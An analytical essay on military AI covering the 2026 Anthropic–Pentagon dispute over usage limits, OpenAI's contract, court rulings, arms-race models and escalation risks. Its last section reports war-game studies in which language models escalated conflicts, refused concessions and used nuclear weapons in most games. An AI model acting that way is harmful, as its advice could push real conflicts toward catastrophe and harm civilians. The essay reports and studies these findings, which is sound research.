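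In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the court's order, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply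 what national defence needs.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

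### Objections from values and from unreliability

Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought frontier models weren't reliable enough yet. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together on making the models more reliable.

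A limit based on unreliability should end once the model is shown to be reliable enough. For example, a supplier could agree to drop the limit once tests show that a model wrongly selects a civilian object in fewer than one case in 10,000. By the arithmetic used earlier, that would take about 30,000 independent trials without an error. A values-based objection to surveillance would remain whatever the tests showed, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective. Better models should therefore weaken Anthropic's case for its limit on weapons and strengthen its case against surveillance.

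In practice, Anthropic mixed objections about reliability with objections of principle. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability. In court, the company said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", without distinguishing weapons from surveillance. Amodei's statement gives no error rate at which Anthropic would accept autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon had some reason to suspect that no test would satisfy the company. But it could have found out by proposing one.

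### What the government did

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

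Hegseth relied on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. This difference later determined the outcome in court.

The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded an approval role in operations. He based the second claim on a meeting in December 2025, where he said Anthropic told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been unworkable in an emergency, such as when a ship has 83 seconds to stop a missile.

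The memo also included complaints that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic gave the court press reports that linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

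The government's later behaviour is hard to reconcile with these fears. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close". According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April. US forces also kept using Claude during the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement.

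### OpenAI's agreement and the wider choice of suppliers

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and announced it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes".

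OpenAI relies on technical control as well as wording to reconcile the two. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own filters, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. This gives it better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had, since Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". Outsiders would need the full contract and access to the filters to judge who is right.

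The published wording on weapons is weaker than OpenAI's list suggests. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 already lets senior officials approve weapons that nobody supervises, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's own prohibitions. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, and that later changes won't loosen it. But the only policy with a version date in the published text is the 2023 directive, and that date appears in a sentence about testing.

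OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only service can't power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on board. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a model on a server could still choose targets for drones that remain connected. CSIS would count such software as an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's filters and staff therefore matter more than where the model runs.

OpenAI obtained a limit on surveillance close to Anthropic's. An amendment of 2 March rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, and requires a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency can use the service. Words such as "deliberate" and "intentionally" still leave room for incidental collection. OpenAI says it doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach the same deal. One possible reason is that the amendment presents the limit as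 consistent with existing law, which the Pentagon may have found easier to accept than a supplier's own rule.

On 1 May, the Pentagon went from one frontier AI supplier to eight on its most secret networks. Michael gave a reason unrelated to the dispute. He told reporters that relying on one model was a mistake because any supplier can fall behind its competitors, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

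Having more suppliers also makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. When only one company's model runs on a classified network, that company's refusal can stop the work until a replacement arrives. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can switch to another. This gives it less protection against an objection that the suppliers share, and OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its three limits.

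### NSPM-11's rule for suppliers

The White House memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, extended the Pentagon's position to the other national security agencies. It tells them to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system, as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that a company may take these actions with prior approval.

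The rule protects troops from losing a system mid-operation because of a political disagreement, an unpaid bill or a change of owner. But it can also delay repairs. If a supplier finds that its model has started mistaking ambulances for military trucks, the supplier must wait for approval before fixing it. An agency could avoid most of this delay by approving certain emergency fixes in advance.

It's unclear how the rule fits with OpenAI's agreement, which leaves the company in full control of its filters. A new filter that blocks requests prevents some uses of the system, and updating a filter may count as a material modification. Either the government has approved such changes in advance, or the company has less control than it announced.

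A company can comply with the rule and still decline to sell its next model on the government's terms, but it risks losing government business. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) quotes the memorandum as allowing termination "for default or for convenience". When the government ends a contract for convenience, it generally pays for the work done so far, whereas a supplier in default may have to pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement.

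### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under the narrower law. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

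On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), read the law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" requires deception or subversion because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that openly enforcing a contract is neither.

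The courts' findings about Anthropic's technical power are compatible. Lin was right that the company can't switch off a model once it is deployed, and the appeals court was right that it shapes each new version through training. The Pentagon could keep an old version indefinitely, but the majority observed that it can't use AI "trapped in amber". The Pentagon's policy of deploying new models within 30 days of release increases the supplier's influence, because every replacement gives the supplier another chance to change what the model refuses. Testers could find most new refusals before they affected an operation by comparing each new version with the old one.

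The courts disagree about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals court as noting that the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic for two years while the company campaigned for AI safety, and acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Lin replied to the same argument that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years, and that Michael's memo listed hostility in the press among the factors that raised the risk. Both could be partly right. The refusal may explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, and the public criticism may explain why the government went much further than ending a contract.

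For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude. On 10 September, about a week after a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta is among those supporting the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

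### Should elected governments decide?

Many people think that a democracy's elected leaders, not its suppliers, should decide how it fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that these decisions belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. The institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, adds that a supplier's power to withhold or restrict a technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company could also restrict its technology for worse reasons than he gave, such as protecting its sales in China.

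The best reply is that a company that won't sell a model for autonomous weapons leaves the government free to buy or build another, so refusing to supply one isn't the same as commanding an army. This is convincing when there are good alternatives and the company states its limits before signing. It is much less convincing when the company is the only supplier on a classified network, as Anthropic was in February, or when it adds a limit after the armed forces have come to depend on the model. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms from the start, but the Pentagon had let itself become dependent on the company's model.

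The government's response also affects whether other suppliers feel free to refuse. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while the company told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions in 2026. A company willing to lose $100 million over a clause might accept the clause if refusing could cost it billions. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and risking designation. If so, suppliers will raise fewer objections, and the Pentagon will miss some that it would have wanted to hear.

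### Do suppliers know better?

Developers train models and see them fail in many settings, so they often know about weaknesses that a customer hasn't found. A company that knows its model isn't safe for some use has good reason to refuse to sell it for that use, just as an engineer may refuse to certify an unsafe bridge. Such a refusal matters more now that the Pentagon has cut its testing staff and left most posts in its responsible-AI division empty.

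A developer may not know how its model performs on a secret network, with military data and an enemy trying to deceive it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise those tests or see the Pentagon's prompts. Companies also have reason to exaggerate a model's reliability to win a sale, or its danger to avoid blame. A sensible contract would require the supplier to disclose the failures it knows about and let independent testers check them. The armed forces could then decide with better information, although a supplier might still refuse to take part.

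### How much does "lawful" settle?

The limits set by an "any lawful use" clause depend on what the law covers and who interprets it. Buying Americans' location records without a warrant is currently lawful. Much of the US policy on autonomous weapons is in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The dispute also shows how uncertain legality can be. The government insisted on 27 February that it wanted only lawful uses, and a court later found several of its actions that day unlawful. Anthropic knew about those actions immediately and could afford good lawyers, but Lin did not suspend them until almost a month later. People under secret surveillance may never learn that they have something to challenge.

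Still, a company's limits can be as vague as a law's, and they are easier to change. There is no agreed minimum number of people who must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass surveillance", and writers disagree about which weapons are autonomous. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in private negotiations, and OpenAI amended its agreement within days. Laws at least come from a public process, apply to every supplier and give courts something to enforce. A company that thinks a law is too weak can campaign for a stronger one, which would protect people even when the government buys from another supplier.

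### Could Congress decide?

Congress could settle parts of this without relying on a company's conscience or the Pentagon's interpretation. It could require a warrant for buying Americans' location and browsing records, a rule that would apply to analysts, older software and all eight suppliers. Amodei notes that members of both parties already oppose such purchases. Congress could also write the main requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law, so that a defence secretary couldn't remove them alone.

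Legislation is slow, however, and a rule written for today's models may not suit the next generation. Legislators may also lack the classified information they need, or agree with the president. These are good reasons to write laws about uses, such as tracking or attacking people, and leave technical standards to agencies that can update them more often. They are weaker reasons to leave the whole question to contracts, which can change even faster and with less public debate.

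So far Congress has done little about suppliers' limits. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings after NSPM-11 appeared on whether faster adoption would leave Americans exposed. Congress could clarify the 2018 law that divided the appeals court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words point to different threats. An amendment could require hostile intent for a supply chain risk, or state that a supplier's restrictions on use can count as one.

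## Competition between states and the incentive to cut safety

A government with full control over its officials and suppliers might still field AI too early because it fears a rival will do so first. Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up with more weapons but no more security. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since the same vehicle-detection system can help to guard a border or to invade across it.

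### Two states and one decision

Suppose two rival states can each field a new system now or test it properly first. A state that hurries alone gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both hurry, these effects cancel out. A hurried system fails with probability p, which costs its owner 20. With p = 0.2, the expected loss from failure is 4, and one state's results are:

| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
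|---|---|---|
| **State takes care** | 0 | −10 |
| **State hurries** | 6 | −4 |

Hurrying makes the state better off by 6 whatever the rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both hurry and each loses 4, although each would have lost nothing if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

In general, hurrying changes a state's result by 10 − 20p. When p is above 0.5, this change is negative, so testing is better whatever the rival does. A state that tests its system while the other hurries still loses 10, but it would lose more by hurrying too.

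The result also depends on who pays for a failure. If half of the 20 falls on the rival or on civilians elsewhere, hurrying costs its owner only 10p, so it pays at any failure rate below 100%. On the other hand, a system that fails may bring no advantage at all. If the owner bears the full cost and gains the 10 only when the system works, hurrying changes its result by 10(1 − p) − 20p, which is positive only when p is below one third. The argument for racing therefore needs an estimate of how often hurried systems fail and who suffers when they do, as well as evidence that a rival is moving fast. (The earlier calculation about delay took the cost of waiting as given, whereas here much of it comes from the rival's choice.)

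### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI.

1. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
2. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
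4. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes disaster more likely by ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when

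s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger µ raises it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
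| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk in every column. Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when the race is close.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found a limit to this result in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may also discover that they are far apart, and then they compete less. Compared with a race in which each team knows only its own capability, full information is more dangerous only if a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

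Few military AI projects resemble this race. A slightly better system for spotting vehicles doesn't end the competition, and both armies can replace theirs the next month. The model fits better if one system could give its owner a lasting advantage, which some people expect of much more advanced AI.

### When states can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which two states can wait until they understand a technology better. Each state starts at one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each round. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the top level of knowledge, the technology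 is perfectly safe. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In the model, the danger is often greatest when the states are level. But when enmity is high and the state that is behind still has a decent chance of winning, a gap between them is more dangerous. The state that is behind gambles on technology it barely understands, and the leader may take more risk to finish first. Stafford and colleagues compare the state that is behind to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. If it is hopelessly behind, it gives up, which is safer still.

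The main results hold when a disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology. States then no longer have to rush to finish before the other side causes a disaster, but they still want to win.

### How safety research can buy speed

Safety research can lead states to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. In the two-state example, suppose researchers cut the failure rate of hurried systems from 60% to 40%. At 60% both states take care and lose nothing, but at 40% both hurry and each loses 8 on average. Further research that cuts the rate to 10% would reduce the loss to 2. If both states had been hurrying from the start, every cut in the failure rate would have reduced their losses.

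The working paper has a similar case, in which enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 25% risk of disaster, neither state deploys anything at first, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. If research lowers the risk to 15%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. The chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's numbers, then rises from about 4% to about 16%.

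This effect is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model, warns that competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But it considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because that result depends on restrictive assumptions. It adds that competitors who already push performance as far as they can may gain little speed by giving up extra safety. A force that is already rushing should therefore welcome better safety methods. The worrying case is a cautious force that receives a method good enough to justify deployment but not to prevent serious failures.

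### Superiority and accidents

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security, because superior weapons may deter attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads, often to states with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety, so American innovation can raise the risk of accidents that harm Americans. Danzig thought keeping humans in the loop would help little, and less over time. He wanted the United States to plan for losing control of some of its systems and to help its opponents avoid accidents.

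Some historical evidence supports this. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military rapidly modernised its aircraft during the Second World War. The country suffered most of that harm itself and hurried anyway, which was probably right in a war of that size. During the Cold War, pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risk from newer technologies, so a government can't use his argument to work out the value of p.

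### Does talk of a race lower safety standards?

American officials describe military AI as a race. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" and tells staff that "speed wins", though the public text names no rival country. The Department of War also lists testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". A later strategy for the Navy and Marine Corps would create an "AI War Council" to pre-approve wartime changes to deployment rules, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

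Speed could make AI safer if a force used it to find and remove faults. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) suggests that the United States could plausibly leapfrog China by learning faster and replacing what doesn't work. That depends on identifying failures, and the Pentagon has cut the staff who do much of that work.

Paul Scharre warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the belief in a race was the real danger, because it would prompt every country to deploy unsafe systems. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this has begun to happen. They contrast the present with the Cold War, when the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year, equal to the ordinary risks of living. He thought that experts in a democracy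 should measure risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. No comparable limit exists for military AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies are setting vague standards of their own instead.

The comparison makes Cold War governments look somewhat more cautious than they were, because Starr's limit was for power stations and governments took far greater risks with the weapons themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West show that officials and companies use the race to justify haste, but they don't measure how much safety has fallen as a result. The cuts to the Pentagon's test office are the best evidence of a real effect, though Hegseth justified them by savings as well as speed. To separate these two motives, researchers would have to compare testing budgets for systems that face a foreign competitor with budgets for similar systems that don't.

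### What Chinese specialists write

Chinese officers would have a stronger reason to hurry if they thought their AI was reliable. Many specialists in China seem to doubt that it is, judging by the worries about data and testing in the journal articles that Bresnick reviewed. China also has less combat experience to train on because it has fought no major war since 1979. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of combat data among America's chief advantages.

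The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to want controllable weapons, because it insists on absolute command of the armed forces. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government called for human control of weapons and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, but it has made "intelligentised" warfare a central aim of military modernisation. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons so narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop once they had started, that few armies would want one.

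None of this shows how cautious China's procurement is, because journal authors don't decide what the army buys and the government knows that foreigners read its position papers. The journal articles are more believable than the position papers because they criticize China's own testing, which is of little use as propaganda. They suggest that specialists on both sides think p is high. But a specialist who believes this may still recommend haste if the other side appears to be ahead, and in the working paper the most dangerous competitor is one that is behind, hostile and capable.

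### Critics of the race idea

Some critics deny that there is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that spending on military AI was far too small to fit the usual definition, which requires rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. That is less obvious now that the Pentagon has requested nearly $30 billion for AI computing in a single year, though this is still only a few per cent of the US defence budget. Much of the growth in AI also comes from companies competing for customers, and would continue without military demand.

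This is a fair objection to the name, but the two-state example holds without an arms race in that sense, as long as each government sees an advantage in fielding first. Two armies could cut testing even while spending less on AI each year.

Another objection is that unreliable weapons deter no one. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than how reliable it is. The criticism is slightly unfair, since the Pentagon also asked for measures of "mission impact". Khlaaf and Myers West add that AI is harder to demonstrate to a rival than a nuclear weapon. A nuclear test is visible from abroad, but a video of a drone swarm may show only the one trial in ten that worked.

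Deterrence depends on what the rival believes, so an unreliable system may deter for years if nobody outside knows about its faults. This tempts states to bluff about how well their systems work. The bluff fails when the rival steals the test results or when war starts, and by then the force may have given up the older weapons that worked.

### What could change the incentives

In the two-state example, a state would hurry even if it knew its rival was being careful, because hurrying alone yields 6, so reassurance would not help. But suppose a lead is short-lived, so that hurrying alone gains only 3, while falling behind still means a loss of 10. With p = 0.2, hurrying alone now yields −1, so each state prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and hurries only if it expects the other to hurry. Openness can then solve the problem by itself. Real governments probably differ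 in which of these situations they think they are in, and diplomats need to find out before they choose a remedy.

Shared testing standards would let each side learn its own failure rate more easily and recognise when the other has tested seriously. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI, which calls for rigorous testing and a way to switch systems off. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it isn't binding, and neither China nor Russia has joined. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a more ambitious bargain, in which the leader shares some technical knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The model is the nuclear bargain, which gives states help with civilian power if they forgo the bomb. When the prize for winning is large, the proposed bargain works only if the gap between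 leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow.

Incident reporting would help most if officials underestimate the chance of failure. Two governments that think p is 0.2 will both hurry, and if the true figure is 0.6, each will lose 12 on average. A few honest accident reports could persuade both to stop without a treaty, and they would need to trust each other only enough to believe the reports. But a government that reports a failure also shows its enemies where to attack. The American and Soviet navies did something comparable in 1972, when they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea and began meeting regularly to discuss violations. The agreement was possible partly because it didn't limit the size of either fleet. Michael Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles.

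Verification is much harder for AI than for missiles, which satellites can count. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs an operator's approval to attack, and a software update could remove that requirement the next day. Inspecting the code closely enough to prevent this would show a rival how to defeat the drone. Sealed logs, opened only after a suspicious attack, would reveal less, but someone would have to check that the owner hadn't altered them.

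The speed of detection determines whether a state gains by cheating. Suppose the two states face the original choice every year with p = 0.2, and both have promised to take care. A state that secretly hurries gains 6 a year until its rival notices, after which both hurry and lose 4 a year. If the rival notices after one year, the losses cancel the gain in a year and a half. If it notices after four years, they take six years to do so, which is longer than many defence ministers remain in office. An agreed penalty could also deter cheating. It would have to exceed 6 for each year of haste if detection were certain, and 12 if inspectors caught only half of all cases.

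### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 parties agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the process should establish which weapons existing humanitarian law forbids and which ones states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

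The parties left most of the important questions open, including whether the instrument will be legally binding and what it will contain. Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. They must do so by consensus, which lets any party block the result. Adopting it as a binding protocol would need a further decision. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the outcome contains no firm commitment. Campaign groups were also disappointed.

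In 1995, members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used them widely. That was easier than banning autonomous weapons would be, because few armies thought such lasers would win a war, while many now think autonomous drones might. An agreement on autonomous weapons might also leave out decision-support systems such as Maven, where a person still approves the target.

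States that want stricter rules could write a treaty outside the convention without waiting for Russia or the United States. Campaigners and sympathetic governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after talks under the convention had produced only partial limits. Most states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never accepted the ban.

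## When battlefield success raises the risk of a wider war

The Geneva talks will take at least two years, and rival armies could clash before they end, using the AI they already have. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Military AI can cause escalation while doing its job well, because engineers seldom include the enemy government's response in the score they train it on. CNAS warns of systems that learn to succeed tactically without regard for strategic stability or the risk of escalation.

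Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are fighting over a border, and one uses software that finds enemy missile launchers and recommends which to attack. If the software helps destroy thirty launchers in an afternoon, that side's commander has won the exchange. But the rival's leaders may widen the war because they can't accept such a defeat. They also have less time to think, since they lose more launchers with every hour of discussion.

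Software that hunts for conventional missile launchers could also destroy part of the force that a country relies on to deter a nuclear attack. China's DF-26, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A government that is losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them while it still can.

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country. Ukraine said that AI steered the drones that lost their signal. The bombers were valuable military targets because they had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they are also part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia replied with conventional strikes, so such an attack doesn't automatically bring a nuclear response. But Russia still had its nuclear missiles on land and on submarines, and a country with a smaller nuclear force might have felt less secure.

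A rival can also mistake an accident for a deliberate signal. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit the mistake publicly. The missile killed nobody and Pakistan did not fire back, but software set to retaliate for every incoming missile probably would have.

### How replies add up

If each side answers a blow with 1.2 times its force, ten replies multiply the force about sixfold. At 0.8 times, the force falls to about a tenth. In general, n replies multiply the force by rⁿ, where r is the strength of each reply relative to the blow before it. The ratio r can exceed 1 even if neither side wants a bigger fight. For example, an army that tries to reply in kind but overestimates the blow it received by 20% answers with 1.2 times the force.

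Leaders can step in only if the time between exchanges is long enough for them to learn what has happened, agree on a new order and get it to their forces, which might take two hours.

| Time between exchanges | Exchanges before the order arrives | Force if r = 1.2 | Force if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One hour | 2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 10 minutes | 12 | 8.9 | 0.07 |

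Leaders can act before the first reply when exchanges are a day apart, but when exchanges are ten minutes apart, the fighting is almost nine times as intense by the time their order arrives. If each reply is weaker than the last, speed does no harm in this example because the fighting ends sooner. Real replies won't follow a constant ratio, since armies run out of missiles and commanders change their minds.

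Commanders want speed because it helps them win. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) accept that AI can make operations faster and more effective, but recommend that planners also study how it changes each side's perception of threats and the time available for decisions.

### What language models do in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, all now obsolete, in three simulated scenarios with ten games each. In each game, one model played all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. The researchers scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

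Every model escalated at first, and none later showed a statistically significant move towards peace. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%.

Payne, of King's College London, found much more nuclear use with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. (The university's summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95% as threats, but the paper reports actual use.) After a nuclear threat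 or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options to make concessions or surrender, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't attribute the whole increase to time pressure. If time pressure is the cause, a model that gives cautious advice in a slow crisis may give much less cautious advice in a fast one.

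The games also included random accidents, which replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent did not know about the change. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. All-out war occurred three times in the tournament, twice through such accidents and once because Gemini chose it.

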